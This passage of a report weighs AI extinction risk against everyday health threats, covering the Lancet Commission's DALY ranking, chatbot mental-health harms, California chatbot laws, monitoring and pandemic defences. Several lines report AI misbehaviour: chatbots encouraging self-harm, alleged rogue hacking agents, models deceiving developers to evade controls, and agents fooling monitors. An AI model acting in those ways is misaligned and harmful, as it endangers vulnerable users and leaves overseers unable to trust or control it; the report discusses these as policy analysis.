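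Researchers compared 177 countries in a 2022 *Lancet* paper and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and each other. Deaths are harder to compare because rich countries, which tend to score higher, also tend to have older populations and more complete records, both of which raise their recorded deaths. The scores may therefore be more useful than they appear from raw death counts.

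In *When to Worry*, Adalja blames the American failure partly on a lack of capacity, including shortages of tests and protective equipment. He also blames bad decisions, such as flawed rules about whom to test, ineffective travel bans and the failure to protect nursing homes. Laboratories and written plans can be counted in an index, but it is much harder to score whether leaders will act early or whether people will believe them. Nigeria's centre had an advantage here because its staff had spent almost two years making decisions together before Ebola arrived.

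Trust is also hard to build once an emergency has started. Ball cites polls in which the share of Americans who rated doctors' honesty and ethics highly fell from 67% in 2021 to 53% in 2024. This decline may make the next emergency harder to manage.

### Panic and neglect

Money for preparedness usually comes after a disaster. Adalja describes a "panic-neglect cycle", in which governments spend heavily while people are frightened and cut back once the danger has passed. When Zika spread in 2016, American researchers had to wait for Congress to approve money because existing funds did not cover that virus. Adalja would fund research on whole families of viruses, so that researchers could start before a new one drew public attention.

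The latest fall in health funding has been steep. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated that international aid for health peaked at about $80 billion in 2021 and fell to about $39 billion in 2025. Some of that fall was inevitable because the peak included emergency spending on Covid-19. But aid fell by about a fifth between 2024 and 2025 alone, mainly because the United States cut its contribution. Within the United States, the CDC has also faced "unprecedented cuts", according to Galea and Maani's *The importance of reimagining public health in an uneasy time*.

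The effects continued into 2026. *Water against stone*, an editorial by three public health researchers, describes patients whose treatment stopped abruptly and health workers left without support. *Things Fall Apart* (Petersen, Marais and colleagues, 2026) describes an "unravelling" of the institutions that control infectious disease across borders.

Most of this money paid for everyday care, such as treatment for HIV and malaria, and wasn't labelled as emergency funding, but cutting it can still weaken preparedness. If donors had closed Nigeria's polio programme in 2013, they would also have lost many of the people who stopped Ebola a year later. Governments are making these cuts while the danger remains. A Lancet Commission put the chance of another pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 within ten years at 23%, according to *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study*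 (Joi, 2024).

### Is extinction a public health problem?

Some writers want health professionals to help prevent human extinction as well as prepare for disasters that most people would survive, such as very severe pandemics. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, a paper accepted by the journal *BMJ Global Health*, argues that public health and the study of existential risk share the aims of protecting populations and reducing health inequalities. It covers dangers including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced AI, and calls for the two fields to work together to make health systems more resilient. This collaboration is at an early stage, and the paper's author had to appeal for donations to cover a publication fee of £1,790, according to Manifund's *Funding APC for BMJ Global Health paper*.

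The *AMA Journal of Ethics* devoted its August 2025 issue to the subject. Kellis (2025), in *Existential Health Care Ethics*, points to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a doctors' group that won the Nobel Peace Prize for campaigning against nuclear weapons. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (2025) proposes a similar coalition for AI, which would study how AI might add to biological threats and how automation affects mental health.

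Kellis goes further in *Why Should Extinction Medicine Be a Specialty?*, arguing that doctors should create a new branch of medicine. Medicine can often treat a disease after it appears, but nobody can reverse extinction, and no profession has accepted a duty to prevent it. Surgeons train for nearly a decade, while people who try to protect humanity as a whole need no training. Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, see less need for a change of values because they think many clinicians already express the relevant values when they care for individual patients.

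Why extinction would be bad determines how much it adds to a doctor's existing duties. *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) distinguishes "equivalence" views from "further-loss" views. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering it involves, which doctors already try to prevent. A further-loss view adds the loss of everything that would have followed, as Parfit did when he compared the two wars. Kellis is wary of longtermism, which gives great weight to humanity's distant future, and links some of its supporters to harmful ideas about eugenics. A doctor can therefore support the campaign without accepting Bostrom's calculations about future people.

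Adalja thinks talk of extinction is often "hyperbolic" and distracts people from public health tasks they could complete. He also warns that exaggeration makes the public trust health officials less. He argues that "nothing fathomable" in infectious disease could end the species, because human immune systems vary so much that almost any disease would leave a substantial share of people alive. Vaccines, drugs and sanitation, he adds, further improve people's chances of survival.

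Adalja's argument is stronger for natural diseases, which have a long record, than for engineered ones. The RAND researchers could not rule out extinction from designed pathogens, and their main reason for doubting it, that isolated communities might escape, doesn't depend on the immune system. Adalja's argument also covers only infectious disease, so it gives no reason to dismiss the risk that people lose control of AI.

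The two sides disagree more about how to describe pandemic preparedness than about what to do. Adalja accepts that preparing for extinction has "synergy" with ordinary pandemic preparedness, and he wants the same faster diagnosis and better treatments as Ball, who is far more worried. But laboratories and vaccines would not stop an AI system that its developers could not switch off. Doctors could still campaign, as they did against nuclear weapons. A new medical specialty is harder to justify, because Kellis's list of relevant knowledge runs from genetic engineering to the eventual death of the Sun, and it is unclear what a doctor trained in all of it would do.

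### Explaining a danger that is unlikely and enormous

In a 2016 report, the Global Priorities Project, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, claimed that an ordinary person was more than five times as likely to be killed in an extinction event as on the road. The comparison used a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from a British government review of climate change. But the review had only assumed that figure for an economic model, and the group later published a correction.

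Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, discussed the episode in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). He doubted that even a correct figure would have changed many minds. People find it hard to keep in mind that something is both terrible and very unlikely, so they tend to focus on one and neglect the other. Which one they focus on depends mostly on how much the danger upsets them, which Sandman calls **outrage**. He compares a hazard that kills 50 scattered people a year with one that has a 1-in-10 chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 within a decade. The expected number of deaths is 50 a year in both cases, but people will probably tolerate the first hazard and refuse to accept the second.

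Extinction ought to cause even more outrage, yet most people do little about it. Sandman suggests several reasons. Some people find the idea unbearable and deny it. Others think nothing can be done, or that it isn't their job. Many round a very low probability down to zero. People may also dislike the proposed remedy more than they fear the danger, or want the benefits of the technology that creates the danger. With AI, he says, the promised benefits make people reluctant to consider that it might take over. Louder warnings won't help people who are in denial or feel powerless, but giving them something useful to do might.

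Sandman says people who are torn about a risk react like a seesaw. If an official insists that a disaster is unlikely, they think about how terrible it would be, and if the official stresses how terrible it would be, they think about how unlikely it is. An official who wants them to take the danger more seriously should therefore say, "Even though it's really awful, look how unlikely it is." People who already have a firm opinion won't react this way.

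This advice comes from forty years of practice rather than controlled experiments, and the same techniques can frighten people about a small danger or calm them about a large one. Sandman admits that clients have sometimes wanted help describing a possible catastrophe without "duly" frightening anyone. Health officials who use his methods can reduce the danger of manipulation by stating the probability, the size of the harm, and how uncertain they are. Sencer and Millar reached a similar view after 1976. They recommend that scientists, rather than politicians, explain the risk in regular briefings and make clear what nobody knows. For a rare disaster, that includes saying at the start that it probably won't happen, so that people don't later take its absence as proof that the precautions were a mistake.

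## Ranking rare catastrophes and everyday harms on one scale

A health minister who knows how likely and how bad a disaster would be still has to weigh it against diabetes and smoking. In October 2026, an expert group published a list that uses the same unit for human extinction and obesity.

*The Lancet*, a medical journal, convened the group as its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health. (A different Lancet Commission estimated the 23% chance of another pandemic like Covid-19.) The idea came from the journal's editor, Richard Horton; Natalia Kanem, then head of the UN Population Fund; and Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). In Stanford Medicine's *Christopher Murray on the Global Burden of Disease* (2026), Murray recalls asking whether the pandemic, climate change and the war in Ukraine were the only things to worry about.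 He says AI was under discussion from the beginning, and that there was "a lot of giggling". However, when IHME (2022) announced the project, its first list of threats included pandemics, conflict and obesity but not AI.

### The gap between two futures

The Commission counts harm in **disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs)**. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For one person,

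DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with illness × severity),

where severity runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Someone who lives for ten years with an illness of severity 0.2 and then dies 30 years early loses 32 DALYs.

For each threat, the Commission modelled a plausible best and a plausible worst future from 2025 to 2100, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. It treats the difference between them as the harm policy could avoid. For climate change, the two futures are warming of about 1.8°C and 4.4°C, and the difference is 1.89 billion DALYs. That total and the others below come from Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026). The last column uses Kanem's figure of roughly 500 million DALYs for Covid-19, so one billion DALYs is about two such pandemics.

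| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025 to 2100 | Equivalent in Covid-19 pandemics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obesity | 23.1 billion | 46 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion | 32 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion | 28 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion | 21 |
| Nuclear war | 9.35 billion | 19 |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | 4 |

The other eleven threats are air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, the collapse of international health aid, conventional war, alcohol, high blood pressure, natural pandemics, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that obesity, education and inequality have the three largest totals. Malicious AI can therefore rank no higher than fourth.

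The Commission nevertheless puts AI and nuclear war at the top of its "pyramid" of threats because only they have "extinction potential" before 2100. The journal's editorial accepted that both dangers are unlikely but warned that either "would inflict an apocalypse on humanity", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). The other 15 threats form the second level. The pyramid therefore sorts threats by worst outcome before expected harm.

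### What the list leaves out

Kanem called the Commission's definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive", since it covers the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change. Obesity and poor schooling therefore count as "major catastrophic" threats, although neither is a sudden disaster. Murray sometimes uses "catastrophic" more narrowly. In June he called climate change a serious risk but "not a catastrophic risk of the century".

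The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it considers them too unlikely before 2100. A rough calculation supports this. If 8.2 billion people each lost 40 healthy years, about what the average person has left, extinction would cost 328 billion DALYs. That is a third more than the 246 billion the Commission expects from all disease and injury between 2025 and 2100. Humanity's long survival suggests that all natural causes of extinction together have less than a 1-in-87,000 chance of happening each year, or about 0.09% over 75 years. Multiplying the two gives less than 0.3 billion DALYs, well below the one billion the Commission requires for a major threat. (Eruptions that left survivors would add something.)

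Mirror life is a harder case. The term refers to hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, and immune systems might have no defence against them. The Commission omitted mirror life because nobody has made such an organism and it is too early to quantify the danger. Nobody has made an AI that could kill everyone either, but forecasters had already estimated the probability of that. Such a ranking can favour dangers whose probability has been estimated over those whose probability has not, and omitting a danger has the same effect on the ranking as giving it a probability of zero.

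The list also has no separate entry for a pathogen engineered without AI. It covers natural pandemics and includes biological weapons under malicious AI.

That label is too narrow. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, quotes the Commission listing "loss of control" among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. This affects how much of the 10.4 billion any one policy could avoid. Murray mentions controls on who can buy the ingredients for making pathogens, which would do little about an AI system pursuing its own aims. He considers that problem the really hard one, because competition with China discourages developers from slowing down.

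### How the forecast determines AI's rank

The Commission had no past cases to model, so it relied on forecasts. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces the Commission's figures to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where the median forecast was about 0.4% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Multiplying such probabilities by 328 billion shows how much the choice of forecast matters. The calculation below is this report's own and is simpler than the Commission's. It assumes that policy could remove the whole risk.

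| Chance of extinction from AI | Who gave it | Expected DALYs | Position among the Commission's other totals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | Superforecasters, 2022 | 1.3 billion | Below climate change |
| 1% | Superforecasters, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3.3 billion | Above climate change, below nuclear war |
| 3% | AI experts, 2022 | 9.8 billion | Above nuclear war, below inequality |
| 5% | Typical AI researcher, 2023 | 16.4 billion | Above education, below obesity |
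| 10% | Hubinger, 2026 | 32.8 billion | Above obesity |

AI ranks above obesity at probabilities above about 7%. The last two rows are less comparable with the rest because the researchers' 5% includes permanent disempowerment and Hubinger's figure covers only ten years. Nobody has shown which of these probabilities is right, so it is unclear whether AI belongs near the bottom of the table or at the top.

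Murray told his Stanford interviewer that it probably doesn't matter whether the risk is 1%, 5% or 10%. That is reasonable for deciding whether to take AI seriously, but the difference matters for a ranking because expected DALYs rise tenfold between 1% and 10%.

The Commission's own total of 10.4 billion DALYs, which both Europa Press and 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026) report, is close to the result for the AI experts' 3%. It corresponds to a 3.2% chance of extinction if each death means 40 lost years of healthy life. The Commission may have used more years per death. It estimates that preventing nuclear war would avoid 133 million deaths and the 9.35 billion DALYs, or about 70 DALYs per death. Perhaps many of the victims would be children, or the total includes illness among survivors. At 70 DALYs per death, the AI total corresponds to a 1.8% chance of extinction.

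Under either assumption, the superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction implies at most about 2.3 billion DALYs. The Commission must therefore have given weight to the experts' higher figure or added many deaths from AI disasters that leave survivors. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity. At 40 years per death, the cases short of extinction would add only about 0.6 billion DALYs if they killed exactly a tenth, and almost 3 billion if they killed half.

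Cribb writes that forecasters collectively put the risk of extinction from AI at 10%, which contradicts Anderson's figures. By the same arithmetic, a 10% risk would produce about 33 billion DALYs, three times the Commission's total. The two totals would match only if policy could remove no more than a third of the risk. Anderson's figures fit the Commission's total better, and they match the tournament's published results.

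The two totals don't support 凤凰网's headline, which translates as "*The Lancet* warns: AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity". They differ by only 11%, and in the simple calculation AI's total falls below nuclear war's once AI's probability drops below 2.9%. More importantly, expected DALYs do not measure the chance of extinction. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the rest alive would add to the nuclear total without counting as extinction.

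The forecasts were also four years old when the Commission published its ranking. The second row of the table shows how the estimate could change for a superforecaster whose only mistake was to doubt that AGI would arrive. A newer forecast, from the institute's 2026 expert panel, covers a different outcome. The panel put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. If exactly a tenth of humanity died, these probabilities would mean about 3.3 billion and 0.7 billion expected DALYs, so AI's place in the ranking is still uncertain with the newer forecast.

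The Commission wants a permanent monitor to keep its estimates current. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an interview summary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as a rolling annual review. The review would replace outdated estimates, but a new forecast of extinction would be no easier to check than an old one.

### How much harm is really avoidable

The gap between the best and worst futures can be much larger than what a government would gain by acting. In an invented example, a disease would cause 40 billion DALYs in the worst future, 30 billion on the world's present course and 17 billion in the best future. The Commission's method would give 23 billion avoidable DALYs, but moving from the present course to the best future would avert only 13 billion. How experts choose the best and worst futures can therefore change the ranking even when they agree about the present course.

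Even the best future might still contain a substantial risk from AI. If the experts' 3% estimate is right but policy could only halve that risk, the avoidable total is 4.9 billion DALYs, less than the total for nuclear war.

The totals also differ in what they include. The climate figure covers only direct harms that researchers can measure now, such as heat and air pollution, and leaves out displacement, drought and effects on mental health. A forecaster asked about extinction from AI can include any route to extinction they can think of. This may explain part of the gap between AI's 10.4 billion and climate change's 1.89 billion, so the totals don't establish that AI is more than five times as harmful.

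Europa Press reports that the totals are meant to show where investment and innovation could make the biggest difference. Where money does the most good also depends on how much harm each dollar prevents, as with AI safety spending. A small programme against a lower-ranked threat might avert DALYs more cheaply than one against obesity.

### The end date and people who are never born

The choice of 2100 caused what Murray calls "almost philosophical debates" within the Commission. Climate scientists argued for a distant date because carbon dioxide emitted today will cause harm for centuries. But even 2100 excludes much of that harm, and it could exclude most of the danger from AI. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller study put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% by 2100 but, using a somewhat broader definition, at 30% over the next thousand years.

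DALYs also leave out lives that never begin. The 328 billion DALYs calculated above for extinction include only the remaining years that people alive now would lose. This fits Parfit's person-affecting view, but on the total view it omits most of the loss.

Dockrill reports that better schooling lowers the projected burden of disease partly by making people healthier and partly by slowing population growth. Some of the 16.1 billion avoidable DALYs therefore appear to be illnesses of people who would never be born in the best future. Fewer births may well be good for other reasons, such as women having more control over their lives. But a measure that improves when there are fewer people to fall ill is a poor guide to extinction, which would reduce the burden of disease to zero.

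### Overlap and the size of a single loss

The Commission calculated each burden separately, so the totals can't be added together. Suppose a man loses ten healthy years to diabetes, and he would have avoided the disease if he had stayed at school longer, earned more or weighed less. The same ten years then count towards education, inequality and obesity, even though preventing all three would save him only ten years.

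Human extinction would end all other harms to people, so a risk of extinction lowers the expected burden of later harms. For example, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in 2050 would reduce the expected burden of obesity after that date by about 10%, if the two risks are otherwise unrelated. Threats can also make each other worse. *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026) reports that the Commission wants governments to tackle them together for this reason.

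The hardest problem is that an expected total can describe either a steady harm or an all-or-nothing risk. Obesity's 23.1 billion avoidable DALYs amount to about 300 million a year, or three Covid-19 pandemics every five years. A 3% risk of extinction from AI has an expected loss of 9.8 billion DALYs, but the actual loss would be either zero or about 328 billion.

Governments can learn from their mistakes more easily with everyday harms than with rare catastrophes. If a programme against obesity fails, officials can see that people are still gaining weight and try something else. With AI safety, decades without a catastrophe could make the spending look either wasted or successful, and officials might not learn that it had failed until a catastrophe happened. Two threats with the same expected DALYs may therefore need very different policies, even if a minister cares equally about every healthy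 year.

The separate class at the top of the pyramid reflects this difference, but probabilities are still needed. The Commission left out asteroids, which could also kill everyone, because the chance is so small. It put AI at the top based on estimates that differ roughly eightfold. According to Cribb, it called its own conclusion about the extinction threats "tenuous".

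## Handling AI's present harms and its extreme risks together

Officials can act on AI without first settling where it belongs in such a ranking. Jay Varma, an epidemiologist who has led outbreak responses in Asia, Africa and the United States, judged the chance of an extinction-level event to be low but not zero in his February 2026 column, *AI can be a transformative health tool. It can also cause harm*. He still thinks natural viruses are the main pandemic threat, though he says his assessment changes daily because AI is developing so fast. At the time, he was most worried about the effect of chatbots on mental health and suicide. He argued that public health agencies already prepare for rare catastrophes while dealing with everyday harms, and that they must now do both for AI.

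How hard it is to handle AI's present harms and its extreme risks together depends on how many of the same laws, tests and staff can serve both purposes, and on whether attention to one danger takes resources from the other.

### Chatbots and people in crisis

For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of those who had, 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, and 63% had told nobody about it.

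OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

These figures count people in distress who use ChatGPT, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Suicidal thoughts are common. In a 2023 government survey cited by McBain and colleagues, a fifth of American high school students had considered attempting suicide. Many of the people OpenAI counted would have been in crisis even if they had never used a chatbot, and a good answer may have helped some of them.

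OpenAI says an October 2025 update cut by about 65% the share of answers about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards. On deliberately difficult test conversations, the share that met those standards rose from 77% to 91%. The company wrote the standards and ran the tests itself. Clinicians also found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from an older one, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

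Outside tests are less reassuring. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews them for Crisis Text Line, which offers support by text message. Chatbots respond better when users state suicidal thoughts plainly than when they hint at them, as teenagers often do. In one study, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time when a message only implied that the user was suicidal. In another, researchers posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, and 44% of the answers contained harmful content.

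Nearly all of these studies used messages that researchers had made up. Zuromski and colleagues found none that followed real young people to see whether chatbots raised or lowered their risk of suicide. Referring users to a helpline, the usual safety measure, may achieve little. In one set of interviews with adults who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis, nobody had used the crisis line it suggested, and some had found the suggestion distressing.

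*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Some may have misunderstood or misremembered the exchange, but the figure is still alarming, and it is strong evidence that chatbots sometimes give vulnerable people dangerous answers. Nobody knows how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent, though, so Varma's comparison lacks a reliable rate even for everyday harms.

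### Lawsuits and California's chatbot laws

Bereaved families have sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* describes one case, in which Kristie Carrier alleges that the company rushed its product out without proper safeguards. Florida also sued in June 2026, apparently the first state to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*.

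At least eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI created the rogue agents that hacked into other companies. Idaho's complaint lists lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in a single sentence. The threat of collapse is much harder to prove than the other allegations. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and is reviewing its misaligned models.

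California had already passed a law on the everyday harms. Under SB 243, set out in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), companies that offer chatbots capable of meeting a person's social needs must:

- tell users that they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
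- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from those minors
- report each year, starting in July 2027, how many crisis referrals they made.

People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Varma doubted that the law would work. A chatbot may still feel like a friend to someone who knows it is a machine, and a company could avoid the duties towards minors by not asking users their age. The law took effect in January 2026, and its first reports are more than six months away. They will include the number of referrals but not what happened to the people referred. A doubling of referrals could mean more users, more distress, better detection or more false alarms.

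The legislature has since replaced the rules for minors with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named for Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. Companies must either work out each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Most of the law's duties start in July 2027. They include assessing risks to children before releasing a chatbot and submitting to independent audits. An early version of SB 243 also required outside audits, but legislators replaced them with self-reporting, according to a California Legislature analysis.

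### Which measures serve both purposes

| Measure | Use against chatbot harms | Use against extreme risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | Counting crises and complaints | Learning about loss of control and near misses |
| Testing before release | Trying out conversations with users in distress | Measuring skill at hacking, weapons work and evading controls |
| Independent audits | Checking age limits and crisis procedures | Checking a developer's safety tests and internal monitoring |
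| Monitoring | Spotting users in crisis | Spotting weapon-makers and disobedient agents |
| Age rules | Protecting minors | None |
| Screening DNA orders | None | Blocking one route to an engineered pathogen |

**Incident reporting** can be modelled on disease reporting in public health. Doctors and laboratories must report every case of certain diseases, such as measles, to the authorities. Shared definitions make the reports comparable, so officials can spot an outbreak, trace contacts and check whether their response is working.

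California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies the idea to extreme risks. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

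A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally count as a critical safety incident. California handles such cases separately, through the referral counts in SB 243 and a reporting system for Adam's Law that the Attorney General will oversee, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Reporting could help address both present harms and extreme risks, but because the state has separate systems, a pattern that spans them could go unnoticed. For example, a single fault might lead a model both to flatter distressed teenagers and to mislead its developers about its work.

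The comparison with disease fails in several ways. An AI developer that reports an incident is reporting its own failure and may be sued for it, whereas a doctor who reports measles didn't cause it. AI incidents also have no agreed definition and no equivalent of the laboratory test that confirms measles. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two published figures. One developer found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, while a survey found that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as "companions". Both could be right, because they measure different things. Finally, one or two near misses a year are too few to reveal a trend, as a hundred measles cases can, so investigators would have to study each one closely, as METR did with the Hugging Face attack.

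**Testing before release** resembles a drug trial. A rule that developers must find and fix serious dangers before release can cover both kinds of harm, but most of the tests differ. Testers can't learn much from a chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager about whether it could help design a virus. Manipulation is an exception, because tests of how far a model will go to influence a user could inform both. Adam's Law makes companies liable if they don't take reasonable measures against emotionally manipulative output, and RAND's researchers thought the ability to persuade or deceive people was one of four things an AI would need to cause extinction.

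Unlike drug trials, which measure what happens to patients, most chatbot tests measure only what the model writes. Nobody can run a trial of an AI takeover. Developers also keep changing their models, whereas a drug stays the same once a regulator has approved it.

**Independent audits** check whether a company does what it claims. An auditor can check whether a chatbot's crisis procedure works and whether safety staff can delay a release in practice. But auditors of extreme AI risks lack the long record of past harms that hospital inspectors base their standards on, so a company could pass every check and still be dangerous.

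**Monitoring** means searching conversations or agents' actions for signs of danger. OpenAI compares its search for users in crisis to testing for a rare disease. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are at risk of suicide, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 135 people at risk and about 1,000 others, so about one flagged user in eight is at risk. Calling the police on everyone flagged could do great harm, while showing them a helpline number does little.

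The problem is much worse for rarer dangers. If one user in a million is trying to make a biological weapon, and a detector catches 90% of such users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, only about one in 1,100 flagged users will be trying to make one. (These detection rates are all invented.) A doctor can follow a positive result with a more accurate test, but no test can show what someone intends to do with an answer about viruses. Unlike most patients, weapon-makers also try to fool the test, and an AI agent might too.

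The last two measures in the table each serve only one purpose. **Age rules** depend on knowing who is a child. Under Adam's Law, a phone's operating system will send the app its user's age bracket. For chatbots on the web, Eichen and Leong expect companies to use methods such as facial analysis or identity documents, because ticking a box won't be enough. A company that excludes minors avoids most of the law's requirements. Anthropic does this, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). But excluding minors doesn't change the extreme risks its most powerful models pose. Public health has long used age limits for alcohol and tobacco, where a shopkeeper can see the customer. Checking ages online may mean collecting sensitive data from everyone.

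When companies that make DNA screen orders, they check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. Varma wants a human to review these orders if AI agents start placing them. Pharmacies control dangerous drugs in a similar way, but a pharmacist knows what the drug does, while a newly designed DNA sequence might be dangerous without matching any known one. A buyer could also look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening also doesn't address chatbots that encourage self-harm or AI systems that gain power without using biology.

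### Pandemic defences as AI safety

Pandemic defences would be useful even if AI never helped anyone make a pathogen. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (2026) that AI makes them even more valuable. He expects AI to help people in the laboratory the way a tutor standing beside you would help you repair a washing machine, far more than a manual could. Safeguards at the leading companies may stop some dangerous users, but they don't cover models that anyone can download and run.

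Tabarrok recommends testing wastewater for new pathogens, developing libraries of vaccines in advance, and planning trials that deliberately infect volunteers, so that researchers can start them quickly. He also wants a pandemic trust fund, prediction markets, and temporary partnerships between government and industry like the one that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. These measures are meant to put money and automatic triggers in place before a crisis, so that the response doesn't depend on politicians acting wisely during one.

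A simple calculation supports his view. The Lancet Commission's 23% chance of another pandemic like Covid-19 within ten years comes to about 2.6% a year. At that rate, a defence costing $1 billion a year pays for itself if it saves $39 billion when a pandemic comes. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about 400 times as much. If AI raised the yearly chance by one percentage point, the defence would have to save only $28 billion. Someone who thinks AI adds no risk could therefore support the same spending.

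Tabarrok admits that he was recommending these measures before the latest warnings about AI. But his claim that they need little continued attention is too optimistic. Someone has to collect and test wastewater every week and keep vaccine designs up to date, and governments tend to cut such work once people stop being frightened. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that health systems often identify threats only after they have begun to spread. It suggests sampling the air and sequencing the genetic material in samples to find unfamiliar pathogens sooner.

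The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina is more cautious about how much AI changes the danger. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), she notes that making a pathogen still requires hands-on laboratory work, and that there is a trade-off between how deadly a virus is and how widely it spreads. Ebola can kill up to 90% of those infected but needs close contact, whereas measles spreads very easily and kills far fewer. The trade-off doesn't always hold, since smallpox spread well and killed about three in ten of those infected. Jetelina accepts that someone might get round it, and adds that AI can also speed up vaccines and diagnosis. Tabarrok replies that faster science protects people only if institutions can turn it into vaccines quickly.

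Pandemic defences do not block other routes to catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half the risk of an AI catastrophe came from engineered pathogens and better defences halved that part. Three quarters of the total risk would remain. An AI that wanted to kill people might also design its pathogen to evade the defences it knew about. Tabarrok's title is therefore true of one part of AI safety, and a government would be mistaken to use it as a reason to skip the rest.

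### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) quotes a related warning from Lina Khan that discussion of new legal regimes should not distract from the fact that existing laws apply to AI. Lind takes Khan to mean that existing law, with modifications, is enough, but Khan's post calls for pursuing new efforts alongside enforcement.

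In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, the first and third in the United States and the second split between the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five news items about AI destroying humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

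Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If such stories distract people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. These are the changes in those ratings, compared with the control group:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
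| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

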